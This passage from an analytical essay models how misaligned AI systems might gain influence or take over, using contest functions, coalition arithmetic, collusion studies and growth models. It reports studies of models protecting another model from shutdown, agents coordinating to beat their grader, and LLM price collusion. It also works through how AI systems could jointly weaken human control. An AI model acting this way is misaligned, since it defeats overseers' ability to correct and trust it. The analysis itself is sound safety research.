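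Dai isn't satisfied, because the rival works backwards from a definite goal rather than reasoning about how to gain influence in general, and the helpful AI has no final goal to work back from. Christiano accepts that the assumption is exactly that good plans for a particular goal can be turned into good plans for keeping options open. That seems right for money and energy, which help with nearly everything. It is less convincing for a plan that depends on one unusual technology, since an AI that had to keep every option open might never develop that technology.

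Dai also suggests that an AI could deliberately choose methods that people would refuse to copy, such as running vast numbers of suffering digital minds. Christiano doubts this is possible. It would require the cruel method to work much better than any acceptable one, and neither gives a reason to expect that.

### From effort to influence

Economists who study conflict have a more flexible way of relating effort to success. A contest function turns each side's effort into its share of a prize or its chance of winning. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock, who used it to study competition for political favours:

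*pᵢ* = *Eᵢᵐ* / (*E₁ᵐ* + *E₂ᵐ* + … + *Eₙᵐ*)

Here *Eᵢ* is the effort of side *i*, *pᵢ* is its share of the outcome or its chance of winning, and *m* determines how strongly the result favours the side that makes more effort. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) calls this kind of number the decisiveness parameter and applies the approach to strikes, lawsuits and crime as well as war.

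If an AI contributes 30% of the effort and a united humanity contributes 70%, the AI gets 30% of the influence when *m* = 1. When *m* = 3, its share falls to 0.3³/(0.3³ + 0.7³) = 0.027/0.370, or about 7%. The table gives results for other two-sided cases.

| Share of the effort | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 1% | 0.0001% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 7% | 0.02% |
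| 55% | 53% | 55% | 65% | 88% |

A decisive contest therefore strongly favours whichever side puts in more effort, whether that is people or the AI. At *m* = 10, an AI that increases its share of the effort from 45% to 55% raises its chance of winning from 12% to 88%.

These figures also assume that people act together. If the 70% belongs to seven separate groups of equal size, then with *m* = 3 the AI gets 79% instead of 7%. Taylor's argument shows how people could limit the damage without uniting completely. If they form two groups that each have 30%, the same as the AI, with 10% left over, the AI's share of the outcome falls to 33%. How people divide themselves up makes no difference only when *m* = 1.

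### What makes a contest decisive

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya survey several ways of deriving these formulas. In one, each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the better performance wins. The more luck matters, the lower *m* is. As *m* approaches zero, the outcome comes to depend only on luck, and as *m* rises without limit, the side that makes the greater effort becomes certain to win.

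A research contest can be a simple example of *m* = 1. Suppose each hour of labour produces one independent attempt at a design, and whoever has the best design gets the patent. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so a side with 30% of the attempts wins 30% of the time. By contrast, when two companies bid for the same data centre, the higher bidder gets it even if the difference is one dollar.

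How decisive a war is depends partly on whether it is easier to attack or defend. James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) treats short wars with decisive battles between roughly equal opponents as a sign that attackers have the advantage. Wars between 1648 and 1789 tended to be long wars of attrition, while those between 1815 and 1914 tended to be shorter and more decisive. Fearon argues that stronger offence also makes results more variable, which can favour peace. Similarly, an AI that would lose everything if its attack failed might prefer to keep working for its owner.

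Tullock's formula has a drawback, however. A side that makes no effort gets nothing, however little its opponent does. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposes an alternative based on the difference between the efforts:

*p₁* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*k*(*E₂* − *E₁*)))

The number *k* sets how much each unit of difference matters. Hirshleifer thinks this version suits conflicts where defeat isn't total because the loser can hide, information is poor, or the winner gets tired. Tullock's version suits an open battlefield with full information.

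Under this formula, the total amount of labour matters as well as each side's share. With *k* at 0.04, an AI that puts in 30 units against 70 has a 17% chance of winning. If both sides put in ten times as much, its chance falls to about one in nine million, although its share is still 30%. The same growth in machine labour would help an AI that was already ahead.

The formula also helps explain why a side might give up. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first puts in about 66 units of effort, and the second does best by putting in none and keeping 6.7% of the prize. An AI that cared only about the distant future could push people into a similar position if they had other things to do with their time. A party's share can also fall as it becomes more productive, as Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas explain in *Economics of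 Conflict*, their overview of the field. A productive party gives up more output for each hour it spends fighting, so it may fight less.

Nobody has measured *m* for a contest between people and AI systems, and there is little evidence even for war. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports an analysis by Ralph Rotte and Christoph Schmidt of battles since 1600. Better leadership raised an attacker's predicted chance of success by 45 percentage points, better morale by 27 and better military intelligence by 26. Raising the ratio of attackers to defenders by one, for example from 2:1 to 3:1, added about 5 points. Technology had no statistically significant effect.

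Opponents in the same war have usually had fairly similar technology, so these results don't show that an AI with much better weapons would gain little from them. The historians who scored leadership and morale also knew who had won, which may have influenced their scores. Still, the study gives a reason not to count only the workers or soldiers on each side.

### When one side's labour is worth more

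An hour of thinking may achieve more on one side than on the other. Suppose each unit of the AI's effort achieves as much as *a* units of its opponents'. Its chance against a united opponent is then

*p₁* = (*a* × *E₁*)*ᵐ* / ((*a* × *E₁*)*ᵐ* + *E₂ᵐ*)

An AI with 30% of the effort gets half of the outcome when *a*, the relative effectiveness of its labour, is 70/30, or about 2.3. If its labour is only twice as effective, it gets 39% at *m* = 3 and 18% at *m* = 10. If its labour is three times as effective, it gets 68% at *m* = 3 and 92% at *m* = 10. An AI with 1% of the effort would need to be 99 times as effective to get half.

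Some advantages come from a side's position rather than the quality of its work. Jia and Skaperdas represent a defender's advantage by raising the defender's effort to the power *m* and then multiplying the result. A multiplier of three gives the defender a 75% chance of beating an attacker who makes the same effort, however decisive the contest is. People begin with many such advantages because they control the data centres, the banks and the army. They would lose these advantages if they put an AI in charge of those things.

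### Property, allies and trust

Jia and colleagues point out that the effort in a contest is produced from many inputs, and labour is only one of them. An election campaign needs advertising space as well as ideas for adverts, and an army needs fuel as well as a plan. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, build their model of the economy on a similar distinction between hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, which supplies the instructions. Neither can fully replace the other.

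An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a side's effort is the square root of its share of cognitive labour multiplied by its share of everything else. If an AI has 90% of the labour and 1% of the other resources, its effort is √(0.9 × 0.01), or 0.095, and people's is 0.315. The AI would get 23% of the influence at *m* = 1 and less than 3% at *m* = 3, despite doing nine times as much thinking as people. If people then gave the AI half of the other resources, it would get 75% at *m* = 1 and 96% at *m* = 3.

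Grace argues that AI systems could be short of these other resources for a long time. They may have no right to own property, vote or receive wages, and people's distrust of them could keep them out of positions of power.

Grace also doubts that intelligence reliably defeats other advantages. Elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, but this doesn't give them control over anybody. Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day fetching water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of the modern person's power comes from living in a society that has accumulated and shared knowledge.

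AI systems differ from clever people in ways that weaken the comparison. Someone with an IQ of 130 has one brain and 24 hours in a day, whereas an AI could be copied a million times. An AI can also read much of what society knows instead of having to rediscover it. Grace concedes that AI systems probably absorb information and coordinate better than people do, so a large number of them might have the advantages of a society as well as those of a genius.

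One reader replied to Grace that a small edge could be enough in competition, since an AI only slightly better at business could beat most companies at once. Grace's essay partly answers this by suggesting that brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers, so the balance might stay much as it was. This works only if the defence lawyers actually work for their clients. People's other resources would also protect them less if AI systems could persuade them to give those resources up. Grace imagines very persuasive AI systems that own no property and keep telling people that AIs are an oppressed minority who suffer.

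Companies may be the best comparison. They can do things no individual could, their goals differ from society's, and they seek power. Grace notes that people don't usually expect them to end the world. But companies are made of people who can refuse orders, and this protection weakens as machines replace the staff. Law and property therefore seem likely to give people a real advantage while AI systems still need human cooperation, but a much smaller one if AI systems run the courts, the police and the power grid.

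### Whether AI power means human disempowerment

AI systems could gain a great deal of power without people losing theirs. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains money and influence, and the patients gain years of life in which they can do more. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns the power to do things, because that helps with almost any goal, so it doesn't show that they will seek power over people.

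According to Bales, people could lose power in three ways. AI systems could dominate them by exercising illegitimate power over them. They could incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build good lives, such as food and shelter. Or they could disenfranchise humanity, so that people no longer shaped civilisation. These need not happen together. If AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left Earth alone, people might live very well but have no say over almost everything that happened.

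An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. Bales points out that this requires a middling level of ability, because a weak system can't control people and a very strong one may not need their work or be threatened by their resistance. There might be no level at which a system is able to control people and still has reason to. Even if there is such a level, trade may serve the system better than force. A system that attacks people risks being switched off, especially if they have other AI systems on their side, and it could get their help by paying them instead.

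This is reassuring about domination, but less so about the other two. A system strong enough to ignore people could still take the land and energy they need. Bales argues that this danger depends largely on whether the system's goals are broad, meaning that they cover long periods and large scales and always leave a use for more resources. Bales concludes that the case for expecting the most radical forms of disempowerment requires strong claims about future AI, and that the existing arguments for those claims are speculative.

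### What might follow a takeover

Growiec and Prettner are more pessimistic. They expect AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people to take over important decisions, either because competition forces people to hand them over or because the AI pursues its own goals. In their main scenario, a single system ends up in charge and people can't reverse this. They argue that this would happen because software can be copied easily onto all available hardware and small differences in ability would grow as systems improved themselves, which amounts to assuming a very decisive contest.

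They write the probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, as

*p*(doom) = *p₁p₂p₃* + *p₁p₂*(1 − *p₃*)*p₄*

Here *p₁* is the chance that such AI arrives within a given period, *p₂* the chance that it then takes over, *p₃* the chance that its goals are wrong from the start, and *p₄* the chance that an initially well-aligned system can't correct its goals later. With an invented value of 50% for all four, the result is 19%. Given a takeover, it rises to 75%, because a good outcome then requires both initial alignment and the ability to correct goals later.

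The paper describes five ways for things to go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all. It might leave something essential out of its idea of human welfare, such as fresh water, or include something deadly, such as a new addictive drug. It might fail to respond as the side effects of growth became more dangerous. Or it might stop working after people could no longer run the economy without it.

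Growiec and Prettner assume that consumption grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover, because slow human decisions hold back everything else. If a takeover goes well, consumption could grow by 20% to 30% a year, as fast as computing power has grown historically. They then ask what chance of immediate extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for this faster growth.

The acceptable risk depends almost entirely on how much people value becoming extremely rich. With 30% growth and a 1% annual discount on future welfare, a planner would accept a 69% risk if each doubling of consumption added the same amount to welfare. If welfare could never exceed a fixed ceiling, however much consumption grew, the planner would accept a risk of only about seven in a million.

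The second figure is so low partly because people in the model begin very close to the ceiling. The paper's results imply that initial consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which welfare is zero. If it were only 50 times that level, the acceptable risks would be about 83% and 0.7%, so the more cautious planner would still reject a gamble with a 1% chance of extinction.

These calculations assume that a misaligned AI in charge would certainly and immediately cause extinction, which Bales's analysis gives reason to doubt. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would probably leave people alive, and one with narrow goals might have no use for most of what people own. The 69% and the seven in a million are therefore acceptable chances of a lethal takeover, and the acceptable chance of misalignment would be higher if some misaligned systems let people live well.

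## Whether misaligned systems would pull in the same direction

Grace thought disaster was less likely than bad goals getting more labour, partly because bad goals conflict with one another. A system whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips loses if another fills it with chess computers. She suggested that people who want a good future may mostly be pushing for the same kind of future.

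Under the contest function from the previous section, it could matter a lot whether bad goals compete or act together. Suppose good goals hold 20% of the labour, bad goals hold 40%, and the rest goes to work that affects neither, such as shampoo adverts. With a decisiveness of 2, influence is proportional to the square of the labour, so the good side counts for 20² = 400. If there are ten competing bad goals with 4% each, they count for 4² = 16 apiece, or 160 together, and the good side gets 400/560, or 71% of the influence. If the bad goals act as one, they count for 40² = 1,600, and the good side gets 400/2,000, or 20%.

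The table shows cases in between, and what happens if the good side is divided too.

| Equal groups of bad goals | Good side united | Good side in two equal camps (combined share) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 71% | 56% |

The bad goals can outweigh the good side even if only some of them unite. If six of the ten act together and the other four compete, the six get 55% of the influence and the good side gets 38%. The result also depends on how decisive the contest is. With a decisiveness of 1, the good side gets 33% however its opponents are divided. At 0.5, division helps the bad goals, and the good side gets 41% against a united opponent but 18% against ten separate ones.

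### Copies and common interests

A developer can run one model as thousands of agents, all with the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. If the model wanted as many chess games played as possible, every copy would want the same games, and ten thousand copies would all work toward one bad goal. They would hardly need to negotiate, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. But if the model wanted a high score for itself, its copies would be rivals despite their identical weights, and their interests would conflict when two of them wanted the same computer.

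Systems with different goals may still share a first aim, because almost any goal that people would block is easier to pursue once people can't switch the system off. In the example, the ten systems could join forces to weaken human control and fight each other afterwards, without agreeing how to divide the result. If the joint attempt succeeds 80% of the time and each system then has one chance in ten of winning the fight, each has an 8% chance of winning the prize, compared with 2.9% if they compete from the start. Joining forces is therefore the better choice for each system unless the later fight would destroy almost two-thirds of the prize.

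Each system also has a reason to leave the risk to the others. If one stays out, the attempt still succeeds 76% of the time. If it can still join the later fight, its own prospects fall only from 8% to 7.6%, a small loss for avoiding the danger of being caught and shut down. Copies that share a goal have more reason to take part, because the whole drop of almost 4 points counts against that goal, not just a tenth of it.

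### Similar training, similar mistakes

Models from different developers learn from similar data and may fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on Helm. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced matches 13% and 33% of the time.

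On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to models' agreement on their errors, and sharing a basic architecture added about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. Better models may therefore be more alike than the variety of developers suggests.

Some of the agreement probably comes from wrong answers that would seem plausible to anybody, and models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals. Shared weaknesses matter more for defence. A company that uses one developer's model to check another's gains little if both miss the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. A trick that turns one model against its owner may also work on others.

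Evidence on values also suggests that models are similar. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten leading models chose what to do in 3,000 real-world dilemmas. The values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, and at 0.99 with those of 47 human participants. If these choices reflect the models' goals, those goals are mostly shared and close to what people want. But the values the models reported on a questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with their choices (0.41 for people). Averages over broad values can also hide disagreement about particular cases.

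Other studies find that models have similar values overall but still differ in some ways. The agents in *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) had broadly similar priorities, but individual models differed on one or two values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs. Some values appeared in most runs of every model, while others were typical of a single model. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that value profiles shift between successive releases in the same family, so an old and a new version of a model may be less likely to work together than their shared name suggests.

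### Whether models favour one another

Models might also cooperate because they treat each other as members of the same group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asked 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, after showing them the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. When the participants had no labels, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 16.7% when the participants were labelled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another.

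Even arbitrary group labels produced the bias. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a mistaken "Group Green" only 4.2% of the time. Human majorities were also outsiders, but they swayed the models about as often as unlabelled participants did. When the models reasoned before answering, they followed unlabelled majorities only 6.7% of the time, and most of the group differences disappeared. This bias is therefore a weak basis for an alliance among agents that reason at length. It could also divide AI systems as easily as unite them, since a colour label was enough to make the models discount another group's answers.

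*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined whether five models acted considerately towards other models in seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated models from their own family better than other models. Opus 4.8 was also more considerate when it had to give up less to help, which suggests that its consideration has limits. The study could not establish why the models behaved in ways that looked considerate.

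tportal's *AI agenti nisu neutralni* describes a study by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models often protected another model from being shut down, even when they had no previous relationship with it. Cooperation has also occurred outside such staged tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier, which tried to beat their grading system, coordinated for days from separate sandboxes. Cooperation is probably easiest among agents from one developer working on one kind of task.

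### Coordinating without talking

Pricing experiments test a harder case, because each of two sellers gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The instructions told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or that its rival was a computer. The agents could see each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate.

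With each of two sets of instructions, 21 runs ended with prices above the competitive level. In a repeat with the newer GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The agents' average price was therefore about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but their profit was only 43% of the way.

The GPT-4 agents kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation. They wrote down plans between rounds, and 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were about avoiding one. Fish and colleagues found that prices rose when they went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and reran the round. Yet when they asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user into collusion, it said it would not.

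This kind of cooperation breaks down fairly easily. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran similar markets with agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They called an agent patient if they instructed it to value long-run profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
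| One patient agent, one simpler learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or information hurt cooperation, but a difference in ability didn't; the larger model led and the smaller one followed. With five sellers, cooperation largely disappeared, which suggests that ten systems with different goals would also struggle to coordinate by watching each other.

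Two features of these markets limit the comparison. The agents couldn't talk to each other, though real agents often can. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. On the other hand, sellers meet hundreds of times and can punish a price cut in the next round, while an attempt to escape human control might happen only once, leaving no chance to punish systems that held back.

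The agents were also making money for their owners, so the experiments show that they can cooperate, not that they want to overthrow anybody. Keeping agents apart to prevent collusion can also lead to miscoordination. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) treats the two as separate failures, and the separate agents in *Worse Together* often failed simply because they didn't coordinate.

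### Promises, informers and better offers

A conspiracy among systems with different owners is vulnerable to informers. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of reporting the plan, the chance that at least one does is 65%. Ten copies of one model might all make the same decision, which would leave the chance of a report at 10%. Rival companies also have a commercial reason to expose each other's misbehaving agents, whereas a company that finds a problem with its own product may prefer to keep quiet.

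People could also offer a misaligned system more influence than its allies would give it. In the earlier example, suppose the ten systems act together and agree to share their 80% of the influence equally, so each expects 8%. If one changes sides, the good side has 24% of the labour against the other nine's 36%, and its influence rises from 20% to 31%. People could promise the defector 9% and still keep 22% for themselves. But the other nine could raise their offer too, because they would lose as much influence as the good side would gain, and the system's choice would then depend on whose promise it believed.

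Neither people nor other AI systems can make very credible promises to a misaligned system. People could retrain it once the danger had passed, and no court would make them keep a bargain with software that can't own property. The other AI systems might have no reason to keep their promises to a weaker ally after winning. AI systems could let each other inspect their weights, but people can't reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and AI systems might not be able to either. Laws that made promises to AI systems enforceable would give people an advantage here, but they would also let AI systems gain property and influence openly.

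### Misaligned advisers who compete for a user

Conflict between misaligned systems can do more than weaken them. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, show that it can give a user advice nearly as good as a perfectly aligned system would offer. They need a condition on the advisers as a group. There must be some weighted mix of the advisers' goals that comes close to the user's own:

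*u* ≈ *c* + *w₁U₁* + *w₂U₂* + … + *wₖUₖ*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, *Uᵢ* is its value to adviser *i*, the weights *wᵢ* can't be negative, and *c* is a constant. The largest error in this approximation is *ε*. In one version of the model, the user tests every adviser and then picks the best. In equilibrium, where no adviser can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the user loses at most 2*ε* compared with having a perfectly aligned adviser. If values run from 0 to 1 and the error is at most 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

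Suppose two drug companies each provide a doctor with an AI adviser. Both advisers want patients to recover, but each also favours its own company's drug by the same amount. The average of their goals is the patients' recovery, because the two biases cancel. If the doctor were getting poor advice, either adviser could win the doctor over by being completely honest. Honest advice would serve the average of their goals better, so at least one adviser would gain by offering it. The doctor doesn't need to know how the advisers' goals are weighted in the average for this to work.

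The result fails if the advisers share a bias. If both also wanted hospitals to hand more decisions over to AI, no average of their goals would remove that wish. This competition therefore can't correct a shared interest in weakening human control. Equilibrium also rules out only changes that one adviser would make alone, so it doesn't protect the user from two advisers that agree never to be honest. The user then effectively faces a single misaligned adviser, the case that *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) analyses. The result also requires that the user can judge the advisers accurately and that the advisers keep behaving as they did in the test.

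To check whether a suitable mix of goals exists, Collina and colleagues asked a language model to score 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 reworded versions of one prompt. They compared the results with the original prompt's scores, which stood in for the user's. The best weighted mix had 52% less error than the best single version. When they tried to match human film ratings, the best mix had 75% less error. Simple averaging did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single version.

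Rewording a prompt produces scattered errors that a good mix can cancel. Kim's study suggests that many models make the same mistakes, and mixing those models would leave more error. In small simulations of the competition itself, however, adding a second adviser usually helped the user considerably.

### One controller for many firms

Joint control doesn't always make misaligned agents worse. In Pinter's baseline model, described earlier, each agent decides alone how much of its firm's AI capacity to divert. An extension divides the firms into *N* equal groups, each of which hands its agents to a common controller, such as an outside AI provider. The controller cares about its clients' total profit and the agents' total proxy score. It diverts capacity until

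*ψ* / (*b₀* + *b*) = *m* × (*γY*/*a*) × [1 − *ℓα* + *α*(1 − *ℓ*)*ea*/*γ*]

As before, the left side is the gain in score and the right side is the loss in expected profit. *Y* is output, *α* = 1/*N* is the fraction of firms under one controller, and *ℓ* is the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%. The sensitivity *e* is the proportional rate at which diversion reduces the income firms can expect to keep. When each controller has only a tiny fraction of firms, *α* is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and the equation reduces to the baseline model.

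A large controller changes the cost of diversion in two ways. When it diverts capacity, its clients need fewer workers and wages fall, which recovers some of the lost profit. This saving (the term −*ℓα*) encourages diversion. But the controller also sees that diversion makes a common loss more likely for all its clients, and this extra cost (the last term) discourages it.

Which effect is larger depends on how dangerous diversion is. In Pinter's main example, agents have a proxy weight of 0.023 and *ℓ* is 0.4. If a single controller ran every firm and there were no risk of a common loss, diversion would rise from 1.4% of capacity to 7.9%. Under the example's severe risk, independent agents could divert as much as 87%, but a single controller would divert nothing. It would know that its own choices determined the risk, so pessimistic expectations about others couldn't lead it to divert.

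This restraint comes entirely from the controller's interest in its clients' future profits. A controller that expected to gain power from a collapse would have a reason to cause one.

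## How shares grow or shrink over time

The agents in Pinter's model can't reinvest the labour they divert. If an agent could, a small share might grow into a large one. If the resources of two sides grow at steady rates *g₁* and *g₂*, the ratio between them after *t* years is

*R₁*(*t*) / *R₂*(*t*) = [*R₁*(0) / *R₂*(0)] × *e*^((*g₁* − *g₂*)*t*)

From a given starting share, how a side's share changes depends only on the difference between its growth rate and everyone else's. A side that starts with 1% of the total has 1/99 as much as everyone else, so it reaches half when that ratio has grown 99-fold. If it grows 10 percentage points a year faster, continuously compounded, this takes ln(99)/0.1, or about 46 years. If it grows 100 points faster, it takes under five. The table shows the number of years to reach half in other cases.

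| Starting share | 2 points faster | 10 points faster | 100 points faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 460 | 92 | 9.2 |
| 1% | 230 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 110 | 22 | 2.2 |

A side that grows faster can start very small and still come to hold half the total. If its growth rate is 10 percentage points a year higher, a side that starts with 1% reaches half in about 46 years, and starting with 0.01% only doubles that time. It also looks harmless for a long time, since the side that starts with 1% still has only 10% after 24 years.

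People can lose share and still get richer. If their resources grow by 3% a year and an AI's by 13%, they will have four times their starting resources when the AI catches up. That growth helps them get food and medicine, but it helps less with land or political influence, because others may outbid them.

A steady gap of 10 percentage points for 46 years is also a lot to assume. Other people can copy a successful investor, and good investments run out. Once the faster side makes up most of the economy, it can keep up its growth rate only if the whole economy grows almost as fast.

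### Patient savers and accurate traders

Growth rates differ partly because some people save more than others. In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey argued that if people differed in how much they cared about the future, the most patient would end up with all the capital and everyone else would live at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980.

Households in Becker's model earn wages, can own capital, and cannot borrow against their future wages. Each has a discount rate, the lowest yearly return that stops it from spending its savings. Suppose the rates are 2% for patient households and 4% for impatient ones. As households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls. Once the return drops below 4%, the impatient households start spending their savings, while the patient ones keep saving until it reaches 2%. The economy can settle only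 when the patient households own all the capital and the others live on their wages.

This result describes where shares eventually settle, but not how long that takes. It also depends on the tax rules. Suppose capital earns 5% before tax, and the tax rate rises with wealth. The patient households stop adding to their wealth when tax takes 60% of the return on the next pound, leaving them 2%. The impatient ones stop when it takes 20%, leaving them 4%. Both groups can then keep some capital permanently. The result also weakens if patient parents have impatient children, or if governments confiscate large fortunes.

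Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) asked a related question about markets in which traders disagree about the future. They assumed that traders could buy a contract on every possible event and that the economy's total resources stayed within fixed limits. A trader's long-run fate then depends on

*k* = ln *β* − *I*

Here *β* is the weight the trader gives to next year compared with this year, and *I* measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. If a trader has a lower *k* than another trader, its share of consumption shrinks towards zero. Traders' taste for risk doesn't affect which of them survive.

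For example, someone who thinks a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads has an *I* of about 0.02. If traders bet on one coin flip a year, that mistake shrinks a trader's share as fast in the long run as being 2 percentage points more impatient.

The conclusion can fail when some contracts don't exist, because an over-optimistic trader who expects high returns may save more and so outlast an accurate one. If the economy grows without limit, attitudes to risk also affect which traders last.

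An AI system could do well on both patience and accuracy. It need not age, and its copies could pursue the same goal for centuries, whereas people die and leave their money to heirs with other plans. If such a system could own property, these results suggest that its share would tend to rise. In Becker's model, impatient people are protected because everybody at least earns a wage, but if machines did all the work, people who had spent their capital would have no income.

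### An agent has to keep what it earns

All of this assumes that savers keep the returns on their savings. Suppose an AI earns 100% a year on the resources it controls, but its owner takes 95% of the earnings. The AI's resources grow by only 5% a year. If people's resources grow by 3% a year, the AI needs 230 years to go from 1% of all resources to half. If it kept less than 3% of its earnings, its share would shrink despite the 100% return.

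In her 2022 list of counterarguments, Grace gives reasons to expect AI systems to keep very little of the benefit of their work. She points out that households sell their work to benefit from society's technology instead of trying to develop their own at home. She expects companies to sell the work of AI systems in the same way, so most of the benefit would go to society at large.

The system's own way to gain power would then be to earn wages, but it probably wouldn't receive any, since nobody needs to pay it to do what it was trained to do. The money would go to its owners. On this view, AI systems could each contribute more to science than the best human geniuses and still not gradually gain power. However, Grace says the systems might take power in the long run if they kept improving and nothing else changed.

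A law against AIs owning property would do little to stop them from controlling other people's assets, stealing, or paying people to hold assets for them. An AI that managed a pension fund, for example, could vote the fund's shares and choose its investments. If it favoured companies that suited its own aims and still earned a decent return, the pensioners might give it more money to manage.

Allowing AI systems to own property would give them a peaceful way to get some of what they want, and something to lose if they broke the law. But it would also let their wealth compound. If an AI's wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, a government would need to tax that wealth at about 10% a year to keep the AI's share constant. The government would have to keep the tax in place while the AI had more money each year to spend on lobbying against it. I therefore think it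 would be unwise to grant AI systems broad property rights before anyone can tell what they want.

### Unemployment and loss of control

Grace (2026) argued in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that people are wrong to treat the two as separate problems. She assumes that AI will do everything better than people, that much of it will consist of autonomous agents, and that these agents will have the wrong goals.

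People turn competence into influence by earning salaries, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Grace thinks that if people lost only their salaries, the result would be a terrible upheaval but probably not extinction. But she finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still compete in politics or persuasion. An AI that was better than people at accounting would probably also be better at investing and campaigning. People could therefore lose resources and influence in many small, familiar ways, without any AI setting out to kill them.

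She allows for exceptions. AI that cared about people could leave them without jobs but well looked after, and an extremely capable system could kill everyone while people still had jobs.

The main difficulty is that people can lose their jobs to machines without the machines gaining the income. Retired people do no paid work, but many have savings and all can vote. If people own the machines, the money that used to pay wages goes to those owners, so most people could become very poor while other people, not AI systems, gained. Suppose wages disappeared entirely while people owned 99% of all capital and AI agents owned 1%. People would collect 99% of the income, and if the agents' capital grew 10 percentage points a year faster than people's, the agents would need 46 years to own half of all capital.

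Grace replies that AI agents would also beat people as investors. This argument works if the agents invest for themselves. If they invest honestly for the pensioner, their skill makes the pensioner richer, and a person's vote counts the same even if they are a poor strategist. So unemployment and loss of control are the same process when the systems that replace workers have their own goals and keep some of what they gain. If the systems are tools, unemployment is mainly a problem of how people share the proceeds, though gradual disempowerment could still turn it into something worse.

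The unemployment rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. It would be more useful to track who receives the income that used to be wages and who decides how to invest it.

### Selection for long-term goals

The results on saving add to the earlier worry that systems with long-term goals might outlast the rest. If AI systems kept their earnings, those with long-term goals would invest more and come to control more resources, even if nobody planned this and such goals were rare at first.

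Systems can also become more common because developers make more of them. This growth happens over generations, so the time it takes depends on how long a generation lasts. In their model of how humans and AI might evolve together, Lo and Zhao put one AI generation, a cycle of training and deployment, at between three months and a year. Suppose systems with long-term goals start as 1% of the total and leave 5% more successors in each cycle than the others do. They would make up half of the total after about 94 cycles, which is about 24 years with three-month cycles and 94 years with one-year cycles.

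Long-term goals may not have this advantage. A system that hoarded computing power for a distant purpose would do less of what its customer paid for, and a developer who noticed would not base the next model on it. Grace's earlier example of cows is similar, because people decide which cows to breed, so long-term planning has not helped cows. The comparison would be weaker if AI systems built their own successors. In that case, according to Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the traits of later systems depend on how good earlier ones were at designing and spreading descendants.

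### Natural selection without a plan

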